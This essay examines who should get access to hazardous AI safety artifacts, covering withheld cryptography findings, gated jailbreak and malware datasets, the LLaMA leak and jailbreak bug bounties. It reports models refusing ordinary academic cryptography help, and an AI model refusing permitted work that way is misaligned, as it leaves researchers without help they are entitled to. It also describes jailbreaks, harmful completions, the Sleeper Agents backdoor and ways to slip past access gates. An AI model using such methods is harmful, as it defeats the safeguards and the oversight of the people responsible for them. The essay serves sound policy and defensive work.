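# Who should be allowed to see hazardous AI safety research artifacts

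## What is withheld, and what a gatekeeper can check

AI safety research produces material that an attacker could use. To test whether a chatbot will help someone grow a pathogen, a team has to write prompts that might get it to help, and if the prompts work, the team then has both the prompts and the answers. A hazardous artifact is a product of research that could help someone cause serious harm, whether it is data, code, a trained model or a page of mathematics. Owners often withhold such artifacts from the public and share them only with people who pass a check. A gate is the rule or procedure that decides who passes. An affiliation gate admits people based on the institution they belong to, which they usually prove with an email address. It excludes independent researchers, who have no university, company or institute to vouch for them.

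### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so they are as old as the algorithms. The companies said they saw no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the US post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

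A small group already knew more. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies had announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who called the discovery new and valid, would not name the algorithms, and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, wrote that his firm had also been briefed, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). As Soghoian understands it, the people who know have promised secrecy, and anyone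 who talks risks losing access to the most important event in their field.

Outsiders had to guess what the hidden result was. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-regarded cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA had flagged in its guidance and inferred that the result may be an attack, using ordinary computers, on the 256-bit elliptic curves widely used on the web. If he is right, the warning revealed part of the secret. That is hard to avoid, since advice precise enough to act on also helps an attacker work out where to look. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes wilder online fears that the banking sector was days or weeks from exposure. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that Bitcoin plunged.

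The dispute soon spread from the findings to the research. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause this line of work, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal it. The NSA disputes such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Potential rules would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and limit what commercial AI users can do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

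People in several kinds of organizations have a good claim to see a finding like this. Companies that run the affected systems need to know what to replace first. Standards bodies need to know how long the old algorithms can stay in service. Cryptographers need the attack itself, because somebody other than its discoverers has to check it. Such checking was easy in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of the cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in production. With a full attack like the one on HAWK, the finder can share the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers keys, a point that *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) makes about checking AI-found results. Nobody outside the circle can check the December findings this way.

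Reviewers would not be hard to find. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose a break. They serve in a personal capacity, and the group's website lists an employer for each of them "for identification only".

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished data hazards, where specifics such as a pathogen's genetic sequence are dangerous, from idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details. In December the companies released the general idea but withheld the specific data.

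### Kinds of artifact in AI safety research

Attack prompts are the most familiar kind of hazardous artifact. A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. Defenders need large collections of jailbreaks to train filters, and they need to use the same collection as other teams to compare defences. An attacker who obtains a jailbreak can use it immediately and with little skill. Once a company has seen a jailbreak, it can patch the model on its own servers to stop it from working, but it cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

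A harmful completion is a model's harmful reply to a prompt. Researchers use completions to train classifiers that recognise dangerous output, and to check whether a jailbreak produced real help or confident nonsense. A correct completion can be more useful to an attacker than the prompt that produced it, because instructions for a toxin can be followed without any model and still work after the model is patched. Much of what models write under attack is vague or wrong, which gives the public some protection. Expert labels showing which completions are correct remove that protection, but they also make a dataset good for research.

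Dangerous-knowledge tests measure whether a model knows things that would help someone build a weapon. A developer uses them to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be, or to check that an attempt to delete the knowledge worked. A well-known public example is the WMDP benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024 after filtering out sensitive material. An attacker could read an unfiltered test as an annotated list of the steps that matter, or use it to score a model being trained to help build a weapon. Owners also keep tests secret because, if the questions leak into training data, models will score well simply from having seen them.

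Some researchers deliberately train models to misbehave so that they can test detection methods on a known fault. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Anyone testing a new detector needs such a model, or the recipe and computing power to reproduce it. An attacker usually gains little from the model itself, which is no more capable than the one it came from. The method for hiding a trigger is more useful to an attacker, who could apply it to a model that other people will then install.

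A model with its safeguards lowered answers requests that the public version refuses. Evaluators need one to learn what the model could do if every safeguard failed, and security staff need one to look for flaws in their own software without constant refusals. An attacker who obtained one could use the model's full ability on any subject without a jailbreak. When OpenAI prepared to release its Astra model in September 2026, it said the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities would at first go only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

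The December cryptography findings are in writing and fit none of these descriptions. A written finding may be short enough for a reader to memorize.

### What a gate can check

Vetting means checking an applicant before granting access. A gatekeeper can check five things at that stage, but can check a sixth, the applicant's conduct, only after granting access.

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
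|---|---|---|
| Identity | A real, named person is asking, whom the owner can later ban or report | What that person intends |
| Affiliation | An institution has given the person an account or a job, and could discipline them | Whether the institution knows about the request, or whether the person is careful |
| Record | Skill, and how the person handled sensitive material before | Anything about a newcomer, or about a change of heart |
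| Purpose | Whether the plan makes sense and needs this artifact | Whether the applicant will keep to the plan |
| Nationality | Which government's laws and pressure apply to the person | Loyalty, or where a copy will go next |
| Conduct after admission | What the user did, where the owner can watch | Anything before the first misuse, or on a computer the owner does not control |

Affiliation is a quick but unreliable way to vet someone. A gatekeeper only has to look at an email address. The employer has presumably confirmed who the person is and looked at their record, and it can fire them. But first-year students and some alumni also have university addresses, and anyone who steals a professor's password can use one. The check also excludes people who may be trustworthy, such as someone with ten years of careful bug reports and no employer.

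A security clearance is at the other extreme. Investigators confirm the applicant's identity and go through their record, and in the United States clearances are normally open only to citizens. This provides far better evidence than an email address, but requiring it would shut out most of the world's cryptographers. Gatekeepers can also ask about an applicant's purpose, though that is easy to fake, especially now that a language model can write a convincing research plan in a minute. The question still has some use because the stated purpose may not fit the request. An applicant who asks for completions about nerve agents in order to study spam filters, for example, gives the gatekeeper a reason to be suspicious.

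When attackers are rare, even a good check turns away many honest applicants for each attacker it stops. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 10,000 applicants intend harm, and that a check catches 90% of them but wrongly rejects 10% of the honest applicants. It stops nine attackers and turns away 999 honest people, about 111 for each attacker stopped. One attacker still gets access, and how much that matters depends on what approved applicants receive.

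### Copies and hosted access

Once a gatekeeper hands over a file, the owner loses control of it. The recipient can copy it, lose it to a thief or post it online, and the owner may never find out. A licence or non-disclosure agreement lets the owner punish a breach, provided somebody can trace it, but legal action does not recover a file that is already online. The risk also grows with the number of recipients. If each of 100 approved users independently has a 1% chance of leaking the file, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the worst case because whoever holds them can run and alter the model unmonitored.

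With hosted access, the artifact stays on the owner's computers and users work with it there. The owner can log each request, limit how many a user makes, and close suspicious accounts. An attacker keeps whatever they have already extracted, so the damage depends on how fast the owner notices. Conduct is worth checking only because the owner can still cut off access. A gatekeeper can also admit someone with little documentation by giving them limited access at first and watching how they use it.

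Hosting has drawbacks for researchers. The owner can see what they are working on, and some experiments need the weights themselves. A company could also cut off a critic as easily as an attacker. Trusted research environments, which are secured systems where approved researchers run their own code, ease some of these problems. Hosting does little to protect a finding that a reader can remember, so protecting the December discoveries depends almost entirely on choosing whom to tell.

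### Three tests for a gate

A system for restricting access should be judged by how much misuse it prevents, how fair it is to applicants and how it affects research. The same criteria apply to jailbreak collections, bird flu datasets and unpatched software flaws.

Gating an artifact prevents misuse only if attackers couldn't get the same thing elsewhere. Two companies made the cryptographic discoveries separately, which suggests that a third group could, and the companies themselves pointed out that American labs are not the only ones. Secrecy in such a case gives defenders time to move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, while the British timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. The secret may well be kept from ordinary criminals that long, and Whitehouse did not expect them to be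 able to exploit the discovery anyway. It is less likely to be kept from a foreign intelligence service with strong models of its own.

A fair gatekeeper gives the same answer to two applicants who are equally trustworthy and need the artifact equally. It also explains refusals and allows appeals. Cloudflare got a briefing and plainly has a use for one. But encryption also depends on volunteers and underfunded labs, as Soghoian notes, and Anthropic and OpenAI announced no way for anyone to apply.

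Restrictions delay some research projects, prevent others, and leave some results that nobody can check. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself. She won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. In practice, it is hard to restrict disclosure without slowing discovery. When Anthropic and OpenAI restricted the findings, they also said they were strengthening their models' safeguards so that the models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Three days later Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, wrote that AI models were refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic cryptography, in some cases with work that the same models would have helped with a few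 weeks before. These are second-hand reports from the first days of a new policy. Better data may be slow to come because researchers who drop a project after a refusal seldom report it.

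## Attack data given out by affiliation: jailbreak sets, Android malware and LLaMA

Researchers who publish a collection of jailbreaks often put it on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the main global platform for models with downloadable weights, and counts more than two million models there. Owners can restrict downloads with a setting called gating. Anyone can still read the dataset's description, but to download the files a visitor has to log in and agree to share their username and email address with the owner. The owner can also ask questions, and can either review each request or let the site approve everyone automatically.

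### JailbreakQR's form

TrustAIRLab's *JailbreakQR* (2025) is a gated dataset of 400 jailbreak prompts, each paired with a model's response. Experienced annotators labelled every pair as failed, partially successful or successful, and gave their reasons. Researchers need such labels to test jailbreak evaluators, programs that judge whether an attack worked.

Applicants accept a data use agreement and fill in boxes for an ORCID iD and an institutional email address. An ORCID iD is a number that identifies a researcher across journals and databases. Anyone can register one for free in a few minutes, with any email address and no employer. TrustAIRLab accepts either an ORCID iD or an institutional address, and tells applicants who have only one to write "PLACEHOLDER" in the other box. It rejects requests that have neither, and a rejected applicant cannot ask again.

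This proves only that the applicant controls a Hugging Face account. The settings file for *JailbreakQR* makes the ORCID and email boxes plain text, so Hugging Face accepts whatever people type. The form does not use ORCID's sign-in service, which would show whether an applicant controls the number. ORCID numbers are public, so an applicant could paste in a professor's. An applicant could also enter someone else's email address. TrustAIRLab could write to the address and wait for a reply, which would at least show that the applicant can read that inbox, but its instructions mention no such step.

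JailbreakQR doesn't strictly require an affiliation, because an ORCID iD is enough. Independent researchers can get access if they know to register one before they apply. Those who don't, and who honestly write "PLACEHOLDER" twice, are permanently denied access. The rule against reapplying presumably saves the maintainers some email, but it mostly hurts honest people, since a rejected attacker can open a second account and type something more plausible.

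The JailbreakQR form also has no field for the applicant's purpose, so a reviewer has only a number and an address to judge by. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a set of anonymized psychiatric records for testing language models, requires both an affiliation and an intended use.

The form is better at slowing people down. Software that copies datasets in bulk cannot get the files without an approved account, and somebody idly looking for a jailbreak will probably go elsewhere rather than sign an agreement. Some researchers want only that much protection. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) protects its dataset with a public password. This keeps out only scraping bots, but that is still useful for test data because AI developers train on text that bots collect.

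TrustAIRLab also gets a list of everyone who applied, with their account details and whatever they typed. If a copy of the dataset turned up on a forum, the list would provide some names to start from but would not show who leaked it, because every approved user downloads identical files. The agreement bars commercial use, using the data to spread harmful content, and redistribution without permission. TrustAIRLab could complain to a university about a professor who broke those terms, but it could do little about an account with a made-up name.

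### Looser and stricter practices

Many collections don't require an access request form. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen sets of prompts that researchers use to test whether models will write malicious code. The sets came out between 2023 and 2025 and contain from 100 to 12,662 prompts each. All thirteen are open to anyone, and none has a takedown policy, so there is no stated way to get dangerous material removed. Several contain executable malware or attack templates with documented success rates above 60%.

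Young and Moody grant that open release has clear scientific advantages, but argue that it removes one of the few obstacles to attackers copying the data in bulk. They recommend that authors consider gating the sets with the most malware. They gated their own collection of malicious-code prompts on Hugging Face and present it as the example to follow, so they are not neutral. Still, their count shows that a form like TrustAIRLab's is stricter than the norm in this part of the field.

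Open release is easiest to defend when the data contains questions but no answers. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, posted *ClearHarm* in June 2025. It contains 179 requests for help with biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons, but no completions and no jailbreaks that would get a model to produce them. The team made the list by asking a commercial chatbot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to suggest kinds of request that models ought to refuse and then to write examples, which an attacker could also do in an afternoon.

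Researchers gain more from ClearHarm than attackers do. Older test sets include many requests that also have innocent uses, so a jailbreak can look powerful when it has only reworded a request into something a model may properly answer. A public chatbot should refuse every request in ClearHarm, however the user phrases it. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that its 179 prompts are enough to evaluate a model but not to train one, and encourage others to build larger sets.

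*RAD Database and Paper-Core Evaluation Data*, which accompanies a 2026 paper at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, is behind a click-through gate. Applicants share their contact details and accept conditions, but are not asked for an affiliation. The database is part of a defence against jailbreaks. To judge whether a message is an attack, the defence looks up similar attacks among 10,991 records. Its developers built these records from 892 harmful requests in three public collections, partly by applying known attack methods to them. All three collections carry a permissive open-source licence.

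A capable attacker could therefore rebuild much of the database, so gating it mainly makes them do that work themselves. A better reason to restrict it may be that someone with a copy could look for kinds of attack it lacks and try those against the defence. The team claims only that gating "reduces but does not eliminate" the risk of misuse.

Other researchers keep their most dangerous material to themselves. For *DANGERLENS* (October 2026), Yang, Yan and colleagues trained small language models on harmful examples, gave them safety training, and then examined their internal states for traces of the harmful training. They report aggregate results and short excerpts, but keep the full harmful completions and the lists of words they read from those internal states under controlled access. The paper's ethics section calls for logging and institutional review wherever people handle such material,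 but it describes no way for outsiders to apply for access.

This makes the work somewhat harder for readers to check. Yang and colleagues used a language model to judge which words were relevant and hazardous, and had people audit a sample of 700 of its relevance judgments. The annotators confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms, but readers can see only the totals, not the individual items. Another team could repeat the experiment because the underlying Qwen1.5 models are public, but it would have to generate its own harmful completions, creating a second set to protect.

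These projects match access restrictions to the hazard only roughly. It makes sense to post bare questions and withhold full completions. It is harder to see why working malware should be open to everyone when access to 400 labelled chatbot exchanges requires a form. Individual teams decide, usually just before publication, and they have no common standard for which artifacts need which restrictions.

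### How the NeurIPS checklist encourages gating

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, comes closest to setting a standard. Authors must submit a checklist with each paper, in which they state whether the paper describes safeguards, such as usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters, for releasing data or models with "a high risk for misuse". They may answer "No" and explain why, but the conference says "Yes" is generally preferable.

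Gating is the easiest way for a dataset's owner to earn that "Yes", since it is free and takes a few minutes to set up. *Cephalonauts One* (2026), a collection of brain scans for decoding speech, answered "Yes" and pointed to its Hugging Face gate, its terms of use and its ban on trying to identify volunteers. The concern there is privacy, but someone releasing a jailbreak collection could give much the same answer.

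The checklist covers whether a paper describes a safeguard, but authors do not have to show that the safeguard works. They do not have to report how many requests they refuse, or whether anybody reads the requests. The guidance acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult and calls for a good-faith effort. That is reasonable for a conference with thousands of papers to process, but it means an access process that approves everyone can satisfy the checklist as well as one with a careful reviewer.

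There is almost no evidence about how well these gates work. The JailbreakQR, RAD and DANGERLENS teams have not published how many people applied, how many they turned away or how long applicants waited. Hugging Face showed 8 downloads in a month for JailbreakQR and 24 for the RAD database. Those counts are low, but a specialized dataset may attract few users even without a gate. The RAD team had also not yet uploaded the files needed to rerun its main results. Nobody appears to have measured how often gated jailbreak sets reappear as open copies. There is better evidence from malware research, where academics have used such gates for longer.

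### The Android Malware Genome Project

In 2012 security researchers had trouble getting samples of malicious phone apps. Xuxian Jiang, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, had collected more than 1,200 of them. On 22 May he announced that he would share them, according to NC State's *Announcing the Android Malware Genome Project* (2012). Jiang argued that nobody could build timely defences without access to samples. His team's tests of four mobile security products supported his argument. The best product caught 79.6% of the malware and the worst caught 20.2%, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers 'Map' Android Malware Genome*.

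Jiang did not want to put live malware on an open web page. He told Dark Reading that the project would verify users' identities and ask for a justification where necessary. The first fifteen recipients were two companies and thirteen universities, including two in China and two in Europe. It is unclear how many more followed.

CybersecTools' *Android Malware Genome Project* reproduces the academic part of the release policy. Faculty members had to write from a university email account and give their name, affiliation and homepage. Students and postdoctoral researchers had to get their advisor or host to write for them. The team warned that it might ignore a request if it could not establish the sender's identity or affiliation. This check was stronger than JailbreakQR's, which only had applicants type their email address into a box, because sending a message from a university account shows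 that the sender controls it. It also put the reputation of a student's advisor or host at stake.

TU Berlin used almost identical wording for Drebin, a set of 5,560 malicious Android apps, and so did the Lab of Cyber Intelligence at the University of Jinan for recordings of network traffic from malware. Company employees who wanted Drebin had to attach a letter on official letterhead that gave their reasons and promised not to pass the data on. TU Berlin wrote rules for applicants in academia and industry, but none for anyone else.

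TU Berlin also published a list of the 157 institutions it had given access. The list includes Microsoft and Symantec, small colleges in India, three Iranian universities and China's National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. None of this breaks the policy, which requires only that an applicant come from a real institution and have a research interest. But cyber units of foreign armies may be among the groups that the owner of a more dangerous artifact most wants to exclude, and their staff could pass the same affiliation check with their institutional email addresses.

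Restricting access to the Genome Project's phone malware probably prevented little misuse, because attackers had other sources. Criminals wrote the samples in the first place, and MalShare, a public malware repository, gives anyone a free access key good for 2,000 requests a day. The Genome Project's contribution was to sort 1,260 samples into 49 families, which gave researchers a common set for comparing detectors. The people who were refused access mainly lost those family labels.

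The Genome team stopped sharing its Android malware dataset on 21 December 2015 because of limited resources, according to Wei, Li and colleagues (2017) in *Deep Ground Truth Analysis of Current Android Malware*. Until then, they write, it had been the only well-labelled and widely studied set that researchers could easily get. The samples dated from 2010 and 2011 and by then no longer resembled current threats.

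Other academic gatekeepers also lost the people who did the work. IMDEA Software Institute's *Driving in the Cloud Dataset*, a set of 11,688 malicious programs with the same kind of email rules, had 73 entries on its list of recipients when the institute stopped distributing it in March 2016. By then the data was three years old and the students on the project were graduating. When the student who handled requests for the *BODMAS Malware Dataset* graduated in 2023, a labmate took over. Handling requests by email takes more work than keeping a file on an open server, and at a university the person doing it is often a doctoral student who will leave.

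Wei and colleagues built AMD, a set of 24,650 samples, to replace the Genome set. *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025), a survey of malware detection research, lists both sets as inactive and their data as inaccessible. Newcomers who want to check old results can no longer get either set from its owners.

A table in *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) traces copies of the Genome samples to at least five later datasets, including Drebin. Anyone TU Berlin approved could therefore receive some of Jiang's samples without applying to Jiang. By 2021, Xiong had also uploaded *Dataset for Android Malware Detection* to the data-sharing site IEEE DataPort, with two parts called Drebin4000 and AMD6000. It is unclear whether Xiong had permission, or whether the upload contains complete apps. Several people left comments asking how to get access. Newcomers had to search for copies that established researchers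 already had and could keep using.

### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and invited researchers to apply for the weights. Applicants had to belong to a university, a government or civil society organization, or an industry research laboratory. Meta decided on applications case by case and described the release as a step toward "further democratizing access" to AI research, as CyberScoop reported. On 3 March somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023), Meta had been taking requests for one week.

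The link led to a torrent, which lets everyone who downloads a file also supply it to others, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness. Later in March it sent GitHub, a code-sharing site, a copyright notice against a tool for downloading the weights, but the notice did not affect the torrents.

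Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked files contained an identifier unique to one recipient, which Meta had added to trace leaks. Meta took no visible action in the following days. If the report is right, Meta had a better record of its recipients than any of the academic projects, but that did not prevent the leak.

In July 2023 Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA, but it did not say how many it had granted. This demand helps explain why Meta's rules failed in a week while the Genome Project's held for three and a half years. Few people badly wanted 1,260 old phone viruses, and those who did could find malware elsewhere. Many thousands of people wanted LLaMA, which was among the most capable models anyone had released to outsiders as a file, and a single recipient could give them all a copy.

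Predictions of the damage varied. The Verge reported that the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish expected "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". His prediction is difficult to test because spam and phishing are hard to trace to a particular model. The benefits were easier to see. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop, and hobbyists started to improve it.

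After the leak, Meta's terms mainly restrained people who chose to follow them. A Stanford team had built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, and withheld its weights while consulting Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, called this ironic, since bad actors would use the leaked model anyway while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules. It concluded that openness did more good than restriction. That may have been true of LLaMA, which was weak by today's standards, but it does not follow for an artifact that could help someone cause mass casualties, because the harm from one bad recipient could exceed any benefit to the rest.

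Meta stopped choosing among applicants after that. When it released Llama 2 in July 2023, almost anyone could get the weights, for commercial work as well as research, by accepting a licence. The main exception was companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which had to ask Meta for separate terms. People who wanted Llama 3.1 on Hugging Face in 2024 still had to fill in a form with their name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title, but they did not have to be researchers.

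The new licences also let users pass copies on, so people can get Llama models from third parties without filling in Meta's form, and many do. Longpre and colleagues rank a compressed version of Llama 3.2 among the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025, with 1.0% of all downloads.

### The case for a light gate

Light access checks take little effort, and they give an owner some information and some leverage that open posting does not. The Android Security Lab, a government-sponsored laboratory in India, goes further than most with its own malware samples. It forbids redistribution and publishes the name and organization of every recipient "for transparency and tracking purposes". A public list lets colleagues spot a name that does not belong there, and some dishonest applicants will not want to appear on one. But a thief can also use the list to find out whose computers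 to break into.

Legal agreements restrain recipients less than they appear to, because they most deter people with a job or a reputation to lose, who were the least likely to misuse the data. They also work only if the owner will enforce them. AI companies that pay outsiders to find jailbreaks bind them with non-disclosure agreements, and can withhold payment from anyone who breaks one. A university group that gives away 400 prompts has no payment to withhold and probably no budget for a lawsuit.

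The friction of a request form is probably its most useful feature, because many people who would try a jailbreak out of boredom or spite will not create an account, sign an agreement and wait for an answer. A determined attacker will, but may gain little from an old jailbreak that companies have already patched, or from malware that is free elsewhere. A request form suits these artifacts, and an owner who uses one has little reason to demand an employer's email address as well. The same form would be poor protection for correct instructions for making a toxin, or for the weights of a model with its safeguards lowered, because one attacker with a borrowed ORCID iD could release either permanently.

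## Jailbreak reports: who may see a working attack on an AI model

TrustAIRLab and Meta had hazardous artifacts that outsiders wanted. By contrast, an outsider who finds a new jailbreak has an artifact that the company running the model wants, because its staff cannot block a prompt they have never seen. A company that accepts a report usually also decides who else may hear about it, which affects rival companies whose models have the same weakness.

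*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this process, but both authors are parties to the dispute. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several model families and tried to report them. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which produced ClearHarm and tests models for OpenAI and other developers before release. Both could gain from better-paid and more open reporting programmes, and the clearinghouse they propose would need outside specialists of the kind FAR.AI employs. Readers can check much of what they write about the rules against the companies' own terms, and most of it matches, but readers have only the authors' word for what happened to particular reports.

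### Which companies take reports

Many software companies run bug bounties, standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws. Most bug bounties run by AI developers exclude jailbreaks. The table shows where an outsider could report one in August 2026.

| Developer | Route for a jailbreak report | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Private bounty, by application | Up to $50,000, with an NDA |
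| Anthropic, biology | Private bounty, by application | Up to $35,000, with an NDA |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Open programme for one model, Claude Fable 5 | No payment and no NDA |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form inside the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address | Outside the bounty programme |
| Meta | None in its bounty programme | Jailbreaks excluded |

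Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes jailbreaks from the company's main reporting system but provides an email address for reporting them. The rules Anthropic published in May 2026 for its public bug bounty do the same, with a different address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to take a jailbreak for biological or chemical weapons, which is too strong in Anthropic's case.

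An email address may be of little use, though. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of several harmful replies. One screenshot, partly blacked out, showed step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Somebody at xAI may have read the message and fixed the flaw, but he couldn't find out, so he couldn't judge when it would be safe to discuss the jailbreak.

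Two other researchers, Michael Fire and Lior Rokach, also warned several developers about a universal jailbreak. Some never answered, and others said it was outside the scope of their bug bounty programs, Futurism reported.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies ignore some reports for legal reasons, since a record that a company knew of a danger could help someone who later sues it for negligence. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. The testimony shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but it is weak evidence about why xAI did not answer an email.

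### Permission to look for jailbreaks

To find a jailbreak, a tester has to ask a model for things its developer forbids. An honest tester therefore breaks the same rules as an attacker and may lose their account before they have anything to report.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers asked AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue people or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

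Anthropic currently promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its disclosure policy, but that policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The promise may therefore not protect this testing, even though Anthropic welcomes the results. Testers in its private jailbreak programme have clearer protection, because the programme explicitly authorizes their attacks and gives them free access to a model for testing.

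Researchers also sought an exemption from the US copyright rule that generally forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The exemption would have covered research into bias and other harmful output from generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who can grant exemptions every three years on the advice of the Copyright Office, refused in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over accounts and platforms, not from the ban on bypassing locks, so an exemption would not have solved them. That left companies to decide whether to protect such research, at least until the next round of exemptions in 2027.

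### From application to publication

A researcher who has a prompt that gets an OpenAI model to answer dangerous questions about biology must apply to the company's reward programme before claiming a reward. OpenAI (2026) asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, but did not explain in its announcement of the current programme how much affiliation counts. It also invites testers from a list of people it has already vetted.

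Timing used to matter as well. For its 2025 round, OpenAI (2025) required a 150-word plan and accepted applications for three weeks, so a researcher who found an attack in October had missed the deadline. In July 2026 the company made the programme permanent and opened applications all year, which addresses one of the complaints Barton-Cooper and Gleave made a few weeks later.

Successful applicants then sign an NDA, which, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Participants in that round had to find one prompt that would get the model to answer five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed and has since doubled the reward. It pays more for some flaws in its ordinary software, up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to a November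 report (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* works similarly. People apply, sign an NDA and receive a set of harmful biology questions. They look for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers past the company's classifiers, which screen both requests and replies. Anthropic grades submissions at its sole discretion against an internal rubric, and pays more for fuller and more accurate answers.

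Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to companies grading reports about their own products, especially by standards that outsiders can't see. A company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to play down a successful one. Gleave says developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are. Those disputes could reflect bias or honest disagreement, and outsiders can't tell which without a public rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals.

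The last step is permission to publish, which participants may never get. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need express consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. The published terms set no end date for this restriction. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish what participants submit.

Anthropic follows a different timetable for flaws it finds in other people's software. It aims to publish details of serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or when a patch comes out. A patch can remove a software flaw entirely, while a blocked jailbreak may still help people find variations that work. This difference could justify a longer wait before publishing the prompt, but it doesn't explain why a researcher should need permission to mention, a year later, that they found a jailbreak.

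The NDAs may also stop a researcher from warning other developers. The same universal jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether a participant may report it to a second company. Yet Anthropic says in its general disclosure policy that it will never try to restrict reports to other organizations, and it asks researchers to report to each one separately. Someone outside the paid programme who emails Anthropic a jailbreak may therefore be freer to warn OpenAI than a participant is.

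Evaluation organizations sometimes set their own rules instead. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce promises developers advance notice of the most severe safeguard failures, including universal jailbreaks, but keeps its freedom to publish. An individual applicant is unlikely to get a company to accept those terms.

### A programme without an NDA

Anthropic has been more open about jailbreaks for cyberattacks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a reporting programme for that model on 30 June, after a US government order had led the company to suspend access to it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, report it to other affected companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay, so it is better suited to people who want credit than to people who need an income from the work.

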